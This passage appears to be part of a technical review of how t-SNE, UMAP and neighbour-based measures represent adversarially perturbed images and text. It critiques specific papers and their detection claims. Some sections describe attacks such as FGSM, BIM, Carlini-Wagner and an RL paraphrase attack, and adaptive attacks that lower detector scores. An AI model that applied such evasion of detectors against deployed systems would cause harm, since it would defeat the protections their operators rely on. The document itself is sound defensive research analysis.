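| Silhouette score of the perturbed set | Yes, even if the pieces are large and compact | Only if classes mix |
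| POP-N | No | Only indirectly: a high score after a successful attack implies it |
| k\* distribution of the perturbed set | Only if other classes lie between the pieces | Only if classes mix, which then looks like fracturing |

Agreement with clean neighbours and the silhouette score together help distinguish how classes have changed. If agreement falls to zero while the silhouette score stays the same, whole classes have moved. If agreement stays high while the silhouette score falls, a class has spread out or broken up without entering a region occupied by another class. If both fall, a useful check is to count, for each original class, how many perturbed images have their nearest clean neighbour in each of the other classes. Class shift is indicated when most of these neighbours belong to one class, and shattering when they are spread over many.

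## What maps and neighbour measurements show for perturbed images

Published maps of perturbed data appear to contradict one another, with the data keeping their clusters in some and the classes mixing in others. Much of the disagreement comes from the space in which researchers measured distance. A small perturbation hardly changes the distances between images in pixel space, but a successful attack has to change the features in the attacked network's last layers. Much of the rest comes from how researchers coloured and fitted the maps.

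### When a pixel-space map should stay intact

Let s be the smallest distance between any two clean images of different classes, and suppose an attack moves each image by at most ε. A perturbed image then lies within ε of its original and at least s − ε from every clean image of another class. If s is greater than 2ε, the clean image nearest to the perturbed one has the original label.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured s in the max norm. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual bound of 0.031. For MNIST the distance is about 0.74, and their bound is 0.1. Attacks within these bounds therefore cannot make the classes overlap in the max norm.

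But t-SNE and UMAP normally use Euclidean distance, and a max-norm distance of 0.21 gives no useful guarantee there, because two images that differ by 0.21 in a single pixel value could in principle be only 0.21 apart. In practice, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74, while unrelated CIFAR-10 images typically lie more than 10 apart, so a map fitted on both clean and perturbed images should keep whatever class structure the clean images had.

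Clean CIFAR-10 images have little class structure in pixel space for an attack to disrupt. In *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection Filtering and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Koroma, Narteni and colleagues (2025) applied UMAP to the pixels of these images and found that the classes already overlapped. MNIST digits form clear clusters in pixel space, but attacks on MNIST often use much larger bounds than attacks on CIFAR-10. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves a digit by a Euclidean distance of 8.4, about as far as turning 70 pixels from black to white. That is far enough to rearrange a map, especially one that leaves out the clean originals, even though 0.3 is less than half the max-norm distance between the closest digits of different classes.

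### Clusters that no longer match their colours

In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) used UMAP to map perturbed MNIST digits. Their classifier labelled 99.3% of clean digits correctly, but 13.2% after FGSM, 15.2% after a version of FGSM with a random first step, and 0.75% after Carlini-Wagner. The perturbed digits still formed clusters, but the clusters no longer corresponded to classes.

The colours on this map are predicted labels. The attack leaves the classifier right on fewer than one digit in a hundred, so hardly any digit would have the colour of its original class even if none had moved on the map. The mixed colours show that the classifier makes different errors on digits in the same cluster, but not whether digits of one class stayed together.

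Morlock and Wang next passed the perturbed digits through a variational autoencoder that they had trained to turn perturbed digits back into clean ones. On a UMAP map of its outputs, the colours matched the clusters again. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder can return data to the original manifold. However, the classifier labels about 99% of these outputs correctly, so nearly all the predicted labels now match the original ones. If the original classes had stayed together, the colours would match the clusters again even if the autoencoder had not moved the points. Comparing the two maps therefore cannot separate the effect of moving the points from the effect of relabelling them.

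Morlock and Wang also tried an attack that searches the autoencoder's internal code instead of changing pixels directly. The outputs formed no obvious clusters by digit. The researchers found that this attack often produced images that looked like a different digit, so the original labels may no longer be correct.

### Error-free detection from map coordinates

Koroma and colleagues use UMAP to detect attacks. They reduced the pixels of 10,000 clean test images and their attacked versions to 2, 3, 5 or 10 UMAP coordinates. They then trained a decision tree to tell the two sets apart. A decision tree classifies each image by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single coordinate. The table gives its accuracy on held-out images for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

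| UMAP coordinates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 64% |
| 3 | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 86% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With ten coordinates, a threshold on one of them is enough to detect attacked images. An MNIST digit counts as attacked if the coordinate labelled "umap9" exceeds 5.113. Koroma and colleagues believe they are the first to detect all Carlini-Wagner attacks on these data sets without false positives.

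The rule may instead be separating two runs of UMAP. According to an appendix, Koroma and colleagues embedded the clean and attacked sets separately, then combined the coordinates in one file. UMAP coordinates have no fixed meaning from one fit to another. They saw this without any attack when they mapped all 70,000 MNIST digits and then only the 10,000 test digits. The cluster of ones moved from the bottom left to the bottom right and changed shape.

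Suppose that in one run a coordinate takes values between 4.8 and 5.0 for every image, and in another run between 5.2 and 5.4. A threshold of 5.1 then separates the runs perfectly, even if both used the same images. One such coordinate is enough, and it is more likely to occur among ten coordinates than among two. This would explain why accuracy rises with the number of coordinates.

Two of their other results are consistent with this. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled their model on only 2.4% of the digits. Some implementations return the original image when an attack fails. If theirs did, nearly all the "attacked" digits were identical to clean ones, and no detector could have separated them by their content. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the model on 99.5% of images, but a decision tree using ten PCA coordinates missed 87% of the attacked images and falsely flagged 15% of the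 clean ones, an average error of 51%, which is no better than guessing. An attack could leave these ten coordinates unchanged and still alter the neighbour distances that UMAP uses. But Carlini-Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 are usually so small compared with the distances between images that they should barely change which images are neighbours.

The appendix also says that Koroma and colleagues fitted UMAP on the clean images before generating the attacks, so they may have used this fit to place the attacked images. Even then, they would have treated the two sets differently, because the clean positions would come from the full optimisation and the attacked positions from UMAP's procedure for adding new points.

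Koroma and colleagues held out 30% of the images and also ran ten-fold cross-validation. These checks show that the tree did not merely memorise individual points, but they do not test whether the rule works on a new map, because the training and test points came from the same fitted maps. A suitable control would process two sets of clean images exactly as they processed the clean and attacked sets. If a decision tree separated those too, the rule would be detecting an effect of the procedure. They report no such control, so the perfect score is not good evidence that the attack changed the distribution of the images.

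### Why misclassification nearly implies class shift in the penultimate layer

In a standard classifier, the output is a linear function of the penultimate layer's features. For features h, class c receives the score w_c · h + b_c, where the weights w_c and the constant b_c are fixed after training, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If an attack changes the prediction from the original class y to class j, the perturbed features h′ must satisfy

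$$(w_j-w_y)\cdot h' + b_j-b_y > 0$$

The left side was negative for the clean image, which the network classified correctly, so the attack must have moved the features across the flat boundary between the two classes. A map on which perturbed cats lie among clean dogs adds little to the fact that the network now classifies them as dogs. The same is true of the t-SNE maps by Gao and colleagues, on which the adversarial images lose their class structure.

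The inequality does not determine how far past the boundary the features go, or whether any clean images of class j are nearby. The region that the network assigns to a class extends far beyond the clean images in it, so the perturbed features could be among the clean dogs, just across the boundary from the cats, or far from all clean images. A penultimate-layer map can help distinguish these cases, and Steinberg and Munro's POP-2 scores show how much the result varies between attacks.

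Steinberg and Munro computed POP-2 from the 512 penultimate-layer features of the attacked CIFAR-10 network. POP-2 is the share of perturbed images whose nearest clean neighbour on the map has the predicted class. The table gives the average over 100 random seeds. Rows marked "Clean fit" use out-of-sample fitting, and the other rows use joint fitting.

| Method | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
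| UMAP | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| Parametric UMAP | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| t-SNE | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP, clean fit | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA, clean fit | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
| UMAP, clean fit | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

The seed made little difference. The standard deviation was below 0.02 for every method except UMAP with a clean fit, where it reached 0.04.

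BIM fooled the network on 99.5% of the images, so a score of 0.995 means that almost every perturbed image lay next to clean images of a wrong class, a nearly complete class shift under the original labels. BIM keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so it tends to push features well past the decision boundary. FGSM takes only one step and failed on 17.2% of the images. These images kept their correct prediction, so they count towards the score if their nearest clean neighbour belongs to their original class. Even if all of them counted, at least 83% of the successfully attacked images had a nearest neighbour of the predicted class.

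The low PCA scores reflect the limits of PCA more than the effects of the attacks. For BIM, the same features score 0.995 with UMAP and 0.406 with PCA, probably because two linear directions are too few to keep ten classes apart. Steinberg and Munro do not give scores for clean images, so there is no baseline for how well each map can do without an attack.

UMAP with a clean fit scored 0.138 for BIM, while parametric UMAP with a clean fit scored 0.977 on the same features. If perturbed images landed at random among ten equally common classes, about 10% would match. The other methods recover the predicted classes well, so something probably went wrong when UMAP placed the new points. Steinberg and Munro call this method "particularly unsuitable" for the problem but don't explain the failure. Placing new clean images on the map would help find the cause, because a similar score for those would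 rule out the attack.

On the maps, the same attack also affects classes differently. In a joint UMAP map of the clean images, vehicles lie on one side and animals on the other, with airplanes and birds connecting them. After FGSM, many airplanes gather between the airplane and bird clusters. Automobiles shift into the truck cluster, while birds spread out the most, which looks closer to shattering. These are visual descriptions of single maps, without a score for each class.

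The attacks also move images to different parts of the same wrong cluster. On the parametric UMAP map fitted to clean images, airplanes perturbed by FGSM occupy the leftmost part of the ship cluster, while those perturbed by BIM occupy the rightmost part. The clean images have the same positions in both cases, so refitting the map does not explain the difference.

### The low Carlini-Wagner score

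The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on every image but had a POP-2 score of at most 0.347. Steinberg and Munro suggest that the score may not suit this attack, or that other mapping methods would handle it better. They leave the cause to future work.

A likely reason is that the attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so it stops just past the decision boundary. The nearest clean image can still belong to the original class, because neighbour distance depends on all 512 features, while the classifier compares two classes using one weighted sum of those features.

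For example, suppose cats lie at 0 and dogs at 10 along the direction that separates them, with the boundary at 5. In the remaining directions, a perturbed cat is 3 from the nearest clean cat and 6 from the nearest dog. If the attack stops at 5.1, the network predicts "dog", but the image is still nearer the cat, at √(5.1² + 3²) = 5.9, than the dog, at √(4.9² + 6²) = 7.7. If an attack like BIM pushes the image to 9, the distances become 9.5 and 6.1, and the dog is nearer.

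The maps fit this account. On the parametric UMAP map with a clean fit, many Carlini-Wagner airplanes lie slightly outside the airplane cluster, which Steinberg and Munro say may reflect the small size of the perturbation. Some also gather above the cluster, in a region with few clean images, which did not happen with FGSM or BIM. If the account is right, a low POP-2 score can come from an accurate map, because many of the images may still lie next to their original class even though the network misclassifies all of them.

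The choice of map must also affect the result, since the same features give 0.347 with UMAP and 0.214 with t-SNE. Some evidence also contradicts the boundary account. In Carlini and Wagner's own CIFAR-10 network, most adversarial images lay in denser regions of their predicted class than the original images did in theirs, which suggests that the adversarial images were well inside the wrong class. Both results can be right, because the networks and possibly the attack settings differed, but the contrast between them makes it risky to generalise from one set of Carlini-Wagner images.

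### Where in the network clean and perturbed images separate

If perturbed images lie beside their originals in pixel space but among other classes in the penultimate layer, they must separate from the originals somewhere in between. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, looked for where this happens in two CIFAR-10 networks that had not been trained against attacks. One was WRN-28-10, a standard network with 28 convolutional layers. The other had 10 convolutional layers and was designed with DENSER, an evolutionary search method.

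They attacked correctly classified images with variants of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They limited the perturbations to either 8/255 in the max norm or a Euclidean length of 0.5, and accuracy fell almost to zero in both cases. For each layer they examined, they applied t-SNE to the clean and perturbed features together and computed an overlap score, which is the share of perturbed images that lie closer to their original than any clean image of another class does.

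In the early layers of both networks, nearly every pair overlapped. In WRN-28-10, the score dropped most in the last of its three groups of layers, where it fell almost to zero. In the DENSER network, the score under the Euclidean bound stayed high through more layers and approached zero only at the last activation layer. Separation generally began earlier under the max-norm bound, as expected, since a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value can be more than three times as long as the Euclidean bound allows.

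The late drop in overlap, from nearly complete to almost none, is more convincing because the definition of overlap is looser in late layers. The clean classes are well separated on the map there, so a perturbed image can move a long way before it stops counting as overlapping. In early layers, classes are usually more mixed, so the allowed distance is smaller.

The DENSER network's score under the max-norm bound is an exception to this pattern. It fell sharply at one early convolutional layer, then returned almost to 1 before the final decline. Later layers may have removed much of the early difference, or the t-SNE map for that layer may have exaggerated it. Valentim and colleagues don't establish which. They cite Cianfarani and colleagues (2022), who compared clean and perturbed representations directly, without maps, and also found high similarity in early layers and almost none at the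 end of undefended networks. The broad pattern therefore does not depend on t-SNE.

In maps of the last layer, coloured by original label, clean images form one cluster per class. Perturbed images form clusters with mixed labels because they have shifted class, and in WRN-28-10 they are also more scattered. Accuracy near zero already implied a large change at the output. The earlier layers are more informative, because the layer where perturbed images begin to separate from clean ones cannot be inferred from misclassification.

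It is unclear how far this applies to other networks, because Valentim and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each design and could not reproduce the WRN-28-10 results after retraining. They also report no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the separation is specific to attacks.

### Overlapping points from a text attack

In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) used a t-SNE map to argue that their attack, TPRL, had preserved the class distribution. TPRL works on text, so it has no pixel bound. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to paraphrase sentences. The reward was higher when the paraphrase lowered a classifier's confidence in the correct label, and when a separate model judged that the paraphrase and the original implied each other.

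To compare the original and adversarial sentences, Kassem and Saad turned them into vectors with an encoder other than the attacked classifier. Mapping the attacked model's own last layer would have been nearly circular. According to their appendix, they sampled 60 sentences per class from each data set and applied t-SNE. The adversarial sentences mostly overlapped with the originals, which they say suggests that the adversarial sentences keep the original class distribution.

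The overlap is partly a result of how the sentences were made. The reward favoured paraphrases with the same meaning, the training data excluded paraphrases with low mutual implication, and the encoder is designed to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Even if every paraphrase lies near its original, the two distributions can differ greatly in total variation, as with small image perturbations.

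Kassem and Saad's similarity scores also suggest larger movements than the map does. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the average cosine similarity between originals and paraphrases was between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the attacked classifier. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.92 and 0.73. Two vectors with a similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart, so a typical paraphrase had moved at least half that distance. They argue that cosine similarity misses some kinds of equivalence in meaning. If so, the map is affected too, because it uses vectors from the same encoder.

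They chose 60 sentences per class after trying other numbers, because it gave "a clear observation" of the effect. They report similar results for other random samples, which makes a lucky sample less likely to explain the effect, but they still chose the sample size for how the result looked. A two-sample test on the vectors would have been more informative, and it could have used more data, since the attack produced an average of 359 sentences for SST-2.

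The claim also depends on labels. Three annotators judged whether 36 of the TPRL sentences from SST-2 still had their original sentiment, and by majority vote 26 (72%) did. With so few sentences, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%, but a substantial minority seem to have changed class. If the sentences keep their original labels anyway, the joint distribution has changed, because the classifiers' accuracy fell from between 53% and 95% on the original test sentences, depending on the data set and model, to between 35% and 42% on the adversarial ones. The map supports only the narrower conclusion that many paraphrases stay near sentences of the same original class in this encoder's space.

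### Neighbour measurements in the full feature space

Measurements in the full feature space avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional map. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such measurements on models that represent images and text together. Each measurement compares the features of one image with those of clean images.

The simplest is the average distance to the k nearest clean images. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) instead considers how the distances r₁, …, r_k to those neighbours compare with the largest of them:

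$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log(r_{\max}/r_j)}$$

LID is 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. A point outside a cluster tends to be almost equally far from many of the cluster's points, which gives it a high LID.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far features z lie from the clean mean μ, allowing for the clean covariance Σ:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

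A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where clean features have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.2 where the standard deviation is 5. The measure is therefore sensitive to small movements in directions in which clean images vary little. The last of the four measures, kernel density, estimates how many clean images lie nearby.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked the models with perturbations of at most 8/255 in max norm. The table shows AUC for ImageNet photographs. AUC is the probability, in per cent, that a random perturbed image is scored as more abnormal than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50. CLIP represents images and text separately, while ALBEF also fuses them in a further network.

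| Measurement | CLIP, attack on image features | ALBEF, attack on image features | ALBEF, attack on fused features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 99.7 | 98.6 | 51.9 |
| LID | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6 | 99.9 | 81.4 |
| Kernel density | 98.7 | 96.8 | 66.8 |

When the attack targeted the image features, these measurements usually separated perturbed images from clean ones very well. On CIFAR-10 with the CLIP model in the table, all four detected at least 95% of the perturbed images with a false-alarm rate of 0.00%. Nearest-neighbour distance and LID need no class labels, so their results apply to the marginal distribution. Subject to sampling error, the total variation distance between the clean and perturbed marginals is therefore at least about 0.95 in that feature space, and hence also in pixel space. This is much stronger evidence of a changed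 marginal than any of the maps.

These results don't imply that every perturbed image lies far from clean ones. The attacks target a model's features directly, whereas Carlini-Wagner seeks the smallest change that produces an error. The scores were also much weaker when the attack targeted ALBEF's fused features. Three of the four measurements use only the image encoder's output, which this attack did not target, while LID also uses the fused layers. On TCL, another model with fused features, the nearest-neighbour AUC for this kind of attack was about 33 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, so perturbed images usually lay closer to their clean neighbours than clean images did.

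Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also present a theorem that perturbed features have a larger average distance to clean features than clean features have to each other, if the perturbed features lie far enough from the clean manifold. Lying off the manifold is not enough by itself. If clean features form a circle of radius 1, the centre is off the manifold but only 1 from every clean point, while two random points on the circle are 1.27 apart on average. The detection results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

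An attacker can also try to keep the measurements normal. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added the nearest-neighbour distance to the attack's objective, the distance's AUC on Flickr30k fell from 99.99 to 67.8 for the same CLIP model and from 99.8 to 51.4 for ALBEF. A similar attack on LID reduced its AUC from 98.5 to 83.8 for that CLIP model and from 99.4 to 31.6 for a second CLIP model. They describe the method as robust to these attacks, but only some of the LID results support this, and the nearest-neighbour results do not. If the adapted images still fool the models, an attack can succeed while being much harder to detect from neighbour distances than ordinary attacks are.

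## What a two-dimensional map can hide or invent

t-SNE has been proven to separate certain kinds of cluster on a map, but clear clusters on a map do not prove that the data have clear clusters, and a shapeless map does not prove that the data have none. This matters for perturbed images because the evidence for cluster shattering or class shift is often a two-dimensional map.

### Clusters that t-SNE provably separates

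Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster. They prove that t-SNE will very probably make every cluster fully visible if the data meet two conditions. The first is that distances within each cluster are similar. No squared distance may be below b/(1 + γ), where b is a value set for each cluster, and every point must have at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b. The second is that every squared distance between points in different clusters is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values, where n is the total number of points. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 points, that minimum is 1.92 times the larger b.

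A joint pixel-based map of clean and perturbed images will almost never meet these conditions. An attack bounded by 3/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.65, while unrelated images are typically more than 10 apart. Each class therefore contains pairs with a squared distance of about 0.42, although most of its pairs are above 100, so γ must be at least 236. With 10,000 images, squared distances between classes would have to be about 2,200 times b. The proof does not cover such a map, although t-SNE may still draw it correctly.

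For Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the proof requires the centres to be about d^(1/4) apart, multiplied by logarithmic factors. This is small compared with the distance from each point to its own centre, which is about √d. In 3,072 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 7.4 and √d is 55.4. The two Gaussian classes that change places under attack have centres 5.5 apart, so the guarantee does not cover them, although PCA separates them clearly.

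In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) study early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE. They prove that during this phase each cluster shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball on the map. They consider it extremely unlikely that two clusters end up in the same place when starting positions are random, but they do not prove this. They infer that the number of clusters on such a map equals the number in the data, which assumes that the data are clustered.

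Both proofs concern the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the finished map. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) note that the theory multiplies the similarities by a factor that grows with the number of points, while standard practice uses 12. In their experiments, the finished map differed considerably from the one at the end of early exaggeration. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that their result still applies to the usual settings for up to roughly 20,000 points. For UMAP, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) write in *EmbedOR* that they know of no significant guarantee.

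Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning. These data sets did not satisfy the conditions that Arora and colleagues require.

### One map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set there is another with much weaker clusters and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps. In a small example, two classes have three points each, with squared distances of 1 within a class and 4 between classes. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

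We can add 96 to every squared distance by giving each point its own new coordinate, equal to √48 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by √48 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 48 + 48 = 96. The squared distances become 97 and 100, and the distances 9.85 and 10. The silhouette score falls to (10 − 9.85)/10, or about 0.015.

The neighbour probabilities that t-SNE computes do not change, because the added constant cancels:

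$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+96)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+96)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-96/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-96/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

With σ = 1, each of a point's two classmates originally has a weight of e^(−0.5) = 0.607, and each of the three points in the other class has a weight of e^(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.62, gives probabilities of 0.375 and 0.084. Adding 96 to every squared distance multiplies every weight and their sum by e^(−48), so the probabilities don't change. Perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so t-SNE chooses the same σ as before, and its later steps use only the probabilities.

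Bergam and colleagues construct data sets with silhouette scores anywhere between 0 and 1 that all share the same t-SNE map, which has a perfect score of 1. They also altered real data, consisting of 50 numbers for each of 2,638 cells, so that the clusters were much less separated, and the resulting map was nearly indistinguishable from the original. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact cancellation, but in their tests on Gaussian clusters, data sets with very different silhouette scores still had similar maps.

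Linderman and Steinerberger's proof does not conflict with this, because they define clusters by t-SNE's similarities, not by distances. By their definition, the data with squared distances of 97 and 100 are as clustered as the data with squared distances of 1 and 4.

That definition has some merit. Adding a constant to every squared distance does not change which of two points is nearer to a third, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours and the same k\* value. Independent noise in many dimensions has roughly this effect, and t-SNE can find clusters underneath it because the constant cancels, an advantage that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. The map is therefore unreliable for judging how far apart the clusters are relative to their size, which is a narrower failing than inventing clusters.

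### Different maps from nearly equal distances

The same cancellation makes t-SNE unstable. If the largest squared distance in a data set is 1, multiplying every squared distance by 0.01 and then adding 1 puts them all between 1 and 1.01 without changing the possible maps. Doing this to two completely different data sets gives them almost identical distances, but their maps remain completely different. Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this instability with 200 points that are all nearly the same distance from one another. Tiny changes to those distances produced a variety of very different maps.

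Li and Mossel prove that if the points are exactly equidistant, the map that minimises t-SNE's cost function puts them all in the same place. Equidistant points have equal neighbour probabilities, so their similarities on the map should also be equal. No more than three separate points on a page can be equidistant, so four or more can have equal similarities only if they coincide. Li and Mossel also prove that for a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere, with the same fixed kernel width for every point, the best map packs almost all the points into a tiny region.

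The software may never find the best map, because it stops wherever the loss levels off. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, argue that if the data are spread symmetrically around a centre, the loss can be level at infinitely many distinct maps. Some of these maps have clusters that the data lack. Their main result depends on two unproven conjectures and does not show that ordinary runs end at these maps. They also report, as Yang and colleagues had, that a map with a lower loss can show the clusters less well.

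Ordinary runs, however, produce false breaks. When Linderman and Steinerberger applied standard t-SNE to points along a simple line in three dimensions, parts of the line interlocked early on and the algorithm could not untangle them later. Saidi and colleagues cite several studies in which t-SNE or UMAP split connected regions. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) warn that false clusters can form in weakly clustered data if early exaggeration goes on too long. They add that if the starting positions are random, the relative placement of clusters after this phase is meaningless. A perturbed class that appears in several pieces on the map may therefore be connected in the data.

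How badly this affects photographs depends on how similar the distances between them are. CIFAR-10 images have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 9 to 32, which suggests that the distances between them vary far more than those between random points in 3,072 dimensions. The 200-point demonstration is therefore an extreme case for images.

### A single point that merges two clusters

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. They then added one point at the mean of the data, and the two groups disappeared from the map. A PCA map of the same data showed both clusters with and without the extra point. The effect persisted when they repeated the experiment with 5,000 points.

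In high dimensions, the mean of a data set is closer to every point than the points are to one another. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, two points of the same class are about 78.4 apart, but each is only about 55.5 from the overall mean. A point at the mean is therefore every other point's nearest neighbour, and Bergam and colleagues call such a point a hub. The map draws every point towards the hub, which pulls the clusters together.

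Their theorem covers a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its neighbour probability to its nearest neighbour. They compare a data set in which all points are equidistant with one that has two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42. After they add a suitable central point to each set, that point is the only neighbour of every other point. The neighbour probabilities are then identical in both sets, so t-SNE maps cannot show which set had clusters. At ordinary perplexities, each point spreads its probability over several neighbours, and the evidence comes from experiments instead.

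One of those experiments used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The language model RoBERTa turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues made each poison point by averaging the lists for ten random articles and then averaging the result with one of two cluster centres, so that the points linked texts on different topics. Adding 220 of these points, about 10% of the data, halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not damage the clusters, so the position of the added points mattered much more than their number.

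### Why extreme outliers disappear

T-SNE tolerates distant points, but its map does not show how distant they are. Bergam and colleagues define the outlier number of a data set as the width of the widest empty band separating one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that for large data sets, no map on which t-SNE can settle has an outlier number above about 3.27, even if the point lies a million diameters away in the original data. In practice, the outlier numbers they saw in the maps seldom exceeded 0.2.

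The limit comes from the way t-SNE scales distances. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are, so in a set of n points an outlier always has at least 1/(2n) of the total similarity. On the map, its similarity to the others falls with distance. Suppose a map of 1,000 points places the outlier 10 units from a group whose diameter is 1. The outlier has at least 1/2,000, or 0.0005, of the total similarity in the data, but at most 0.00002 on the map. Because its share in the data is at least 25 times larger, the algorithm pulls the outlier towards the group.

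In a dataset of 5,050 card payments, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent payments apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate ones. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is unsuitable for finding outliers.

### UMAP shares most of these faults

UMAP scales distances separately for each point, which removes most, but not all, of any constant added to that point's distances. When Bergam and colleagues applied UMAP to the real and altered cell data, the clusters looked much the same in both maps, although their positions changed. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points.

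A single poison point did less damage to a UMAP map than to a t-SNE map, but several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, which could make the clusters less distinct, whereas t-SNE often put them at the edge. All of this evidence on UMAP is experimental, so it shows that the faults occur but not how large they can get.

### From crafted points to adversarial images

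Bergam and colleagues chose their points to mislead the map and did not attack a classifier, so any conclusion about adversarial images drawn from their results is an inference.

A map can miss a large change in the marginal distribution. Suppose an attack moves every image by the same length ℓ, each in its own direction, at right angles to the data and to all the other perturbations. The squared distance between any two images then rises by the same amount, 2ℓ², so a t-SNE map of the perturbed set alone is the same as a map of the clean originals, even if ℓ is enormous and a detector could identify every perturbed image.

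Fitting the map to both sets together does not solve this. The squared distance from a perturbed image to a clean image other than its original rises by only ℓ², so perturbed images are closer to clean images than to one another. Their neighbours on the map will be mostly clean images of their original class, and the two sets will look well mixed. Real perturbations only partly fit this description, because different images' perturbations can share directions, and in the attacked network's last layers they push images towards other classes. If the perturbed images move together into a distant region, they become one another's neighbours, and t-SNE can draw them as a separate cluster, though the width of the gap around it would still mean little.

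Hubs are less of a concern in pixel space, because a perturbed image stays so close to its original that it can hardly become the nearest neighbour of thousands of others unless the original already was. In feature space, an attack that stops near the decision boundary could leave images between the clusters, much as the poison points lay between news topics. Those images might pull the clean clusters together on a joint map and make it look as if the attack had damaged the clean classes. Bergam and colleagues did not test this.

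### What any flat map has to lose

Some of the loss comes from having only two dimensions and would remain with a better algorithm. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions a map needs to place all neighbours closer together than some threshold and all non-neighbours farther apart than it. The hub is a neighbour of every point, but the other points need not be neighbours of one another. In two dimensions, at most five points can lie within the threshold distance of the hub while staying farther than that from one another, whereas a space with thousands of dimensions has room for thousands.

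Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to preserve them grows at least in proportion to log n, whatever kind of space the map uses. This holds even when the data have pronounced clusters, so a map can show the right clusters and still misrepresent which points are neighbours. For ordinary Euclidean maps, they cite an older and much stronger result that almost all patterns among 10,000 points need at least 667 dimensions.

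A result about "almost all possible patterns" may not hold for almost all data sets, because neighbours in real data are not random. Some patterns, such as points along a curve or a ring, fit in two dimensions without error. The general bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. For 10,000 points it requires only 1.9 dimensions, which does not rule out an error-free two-dimensional map. The loss for a particular set of images has to be measured.

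In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter used data on gene activity in single cells to compare each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping with t-SNE or UMAP. The average Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct cells in the two lists that appear in only one of them, was consistently above 0.7. A value of 0.7 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Much of the loss occurred before the final map, when PCA reduced the data to 50 dimensions.

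Another of their tests resembles the comparison of clean and perturbed images. They combined data from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, and measured how many of each cell's neighbours came from the same group. With one way of scaling the data, the groups were well mixed in the original space but looked more separate on the UMAP map. With another, some cells had no neighbours from the other group, but the map showed the groups as well mixed. A map can evidently understate or overstate how much two sets overlap.

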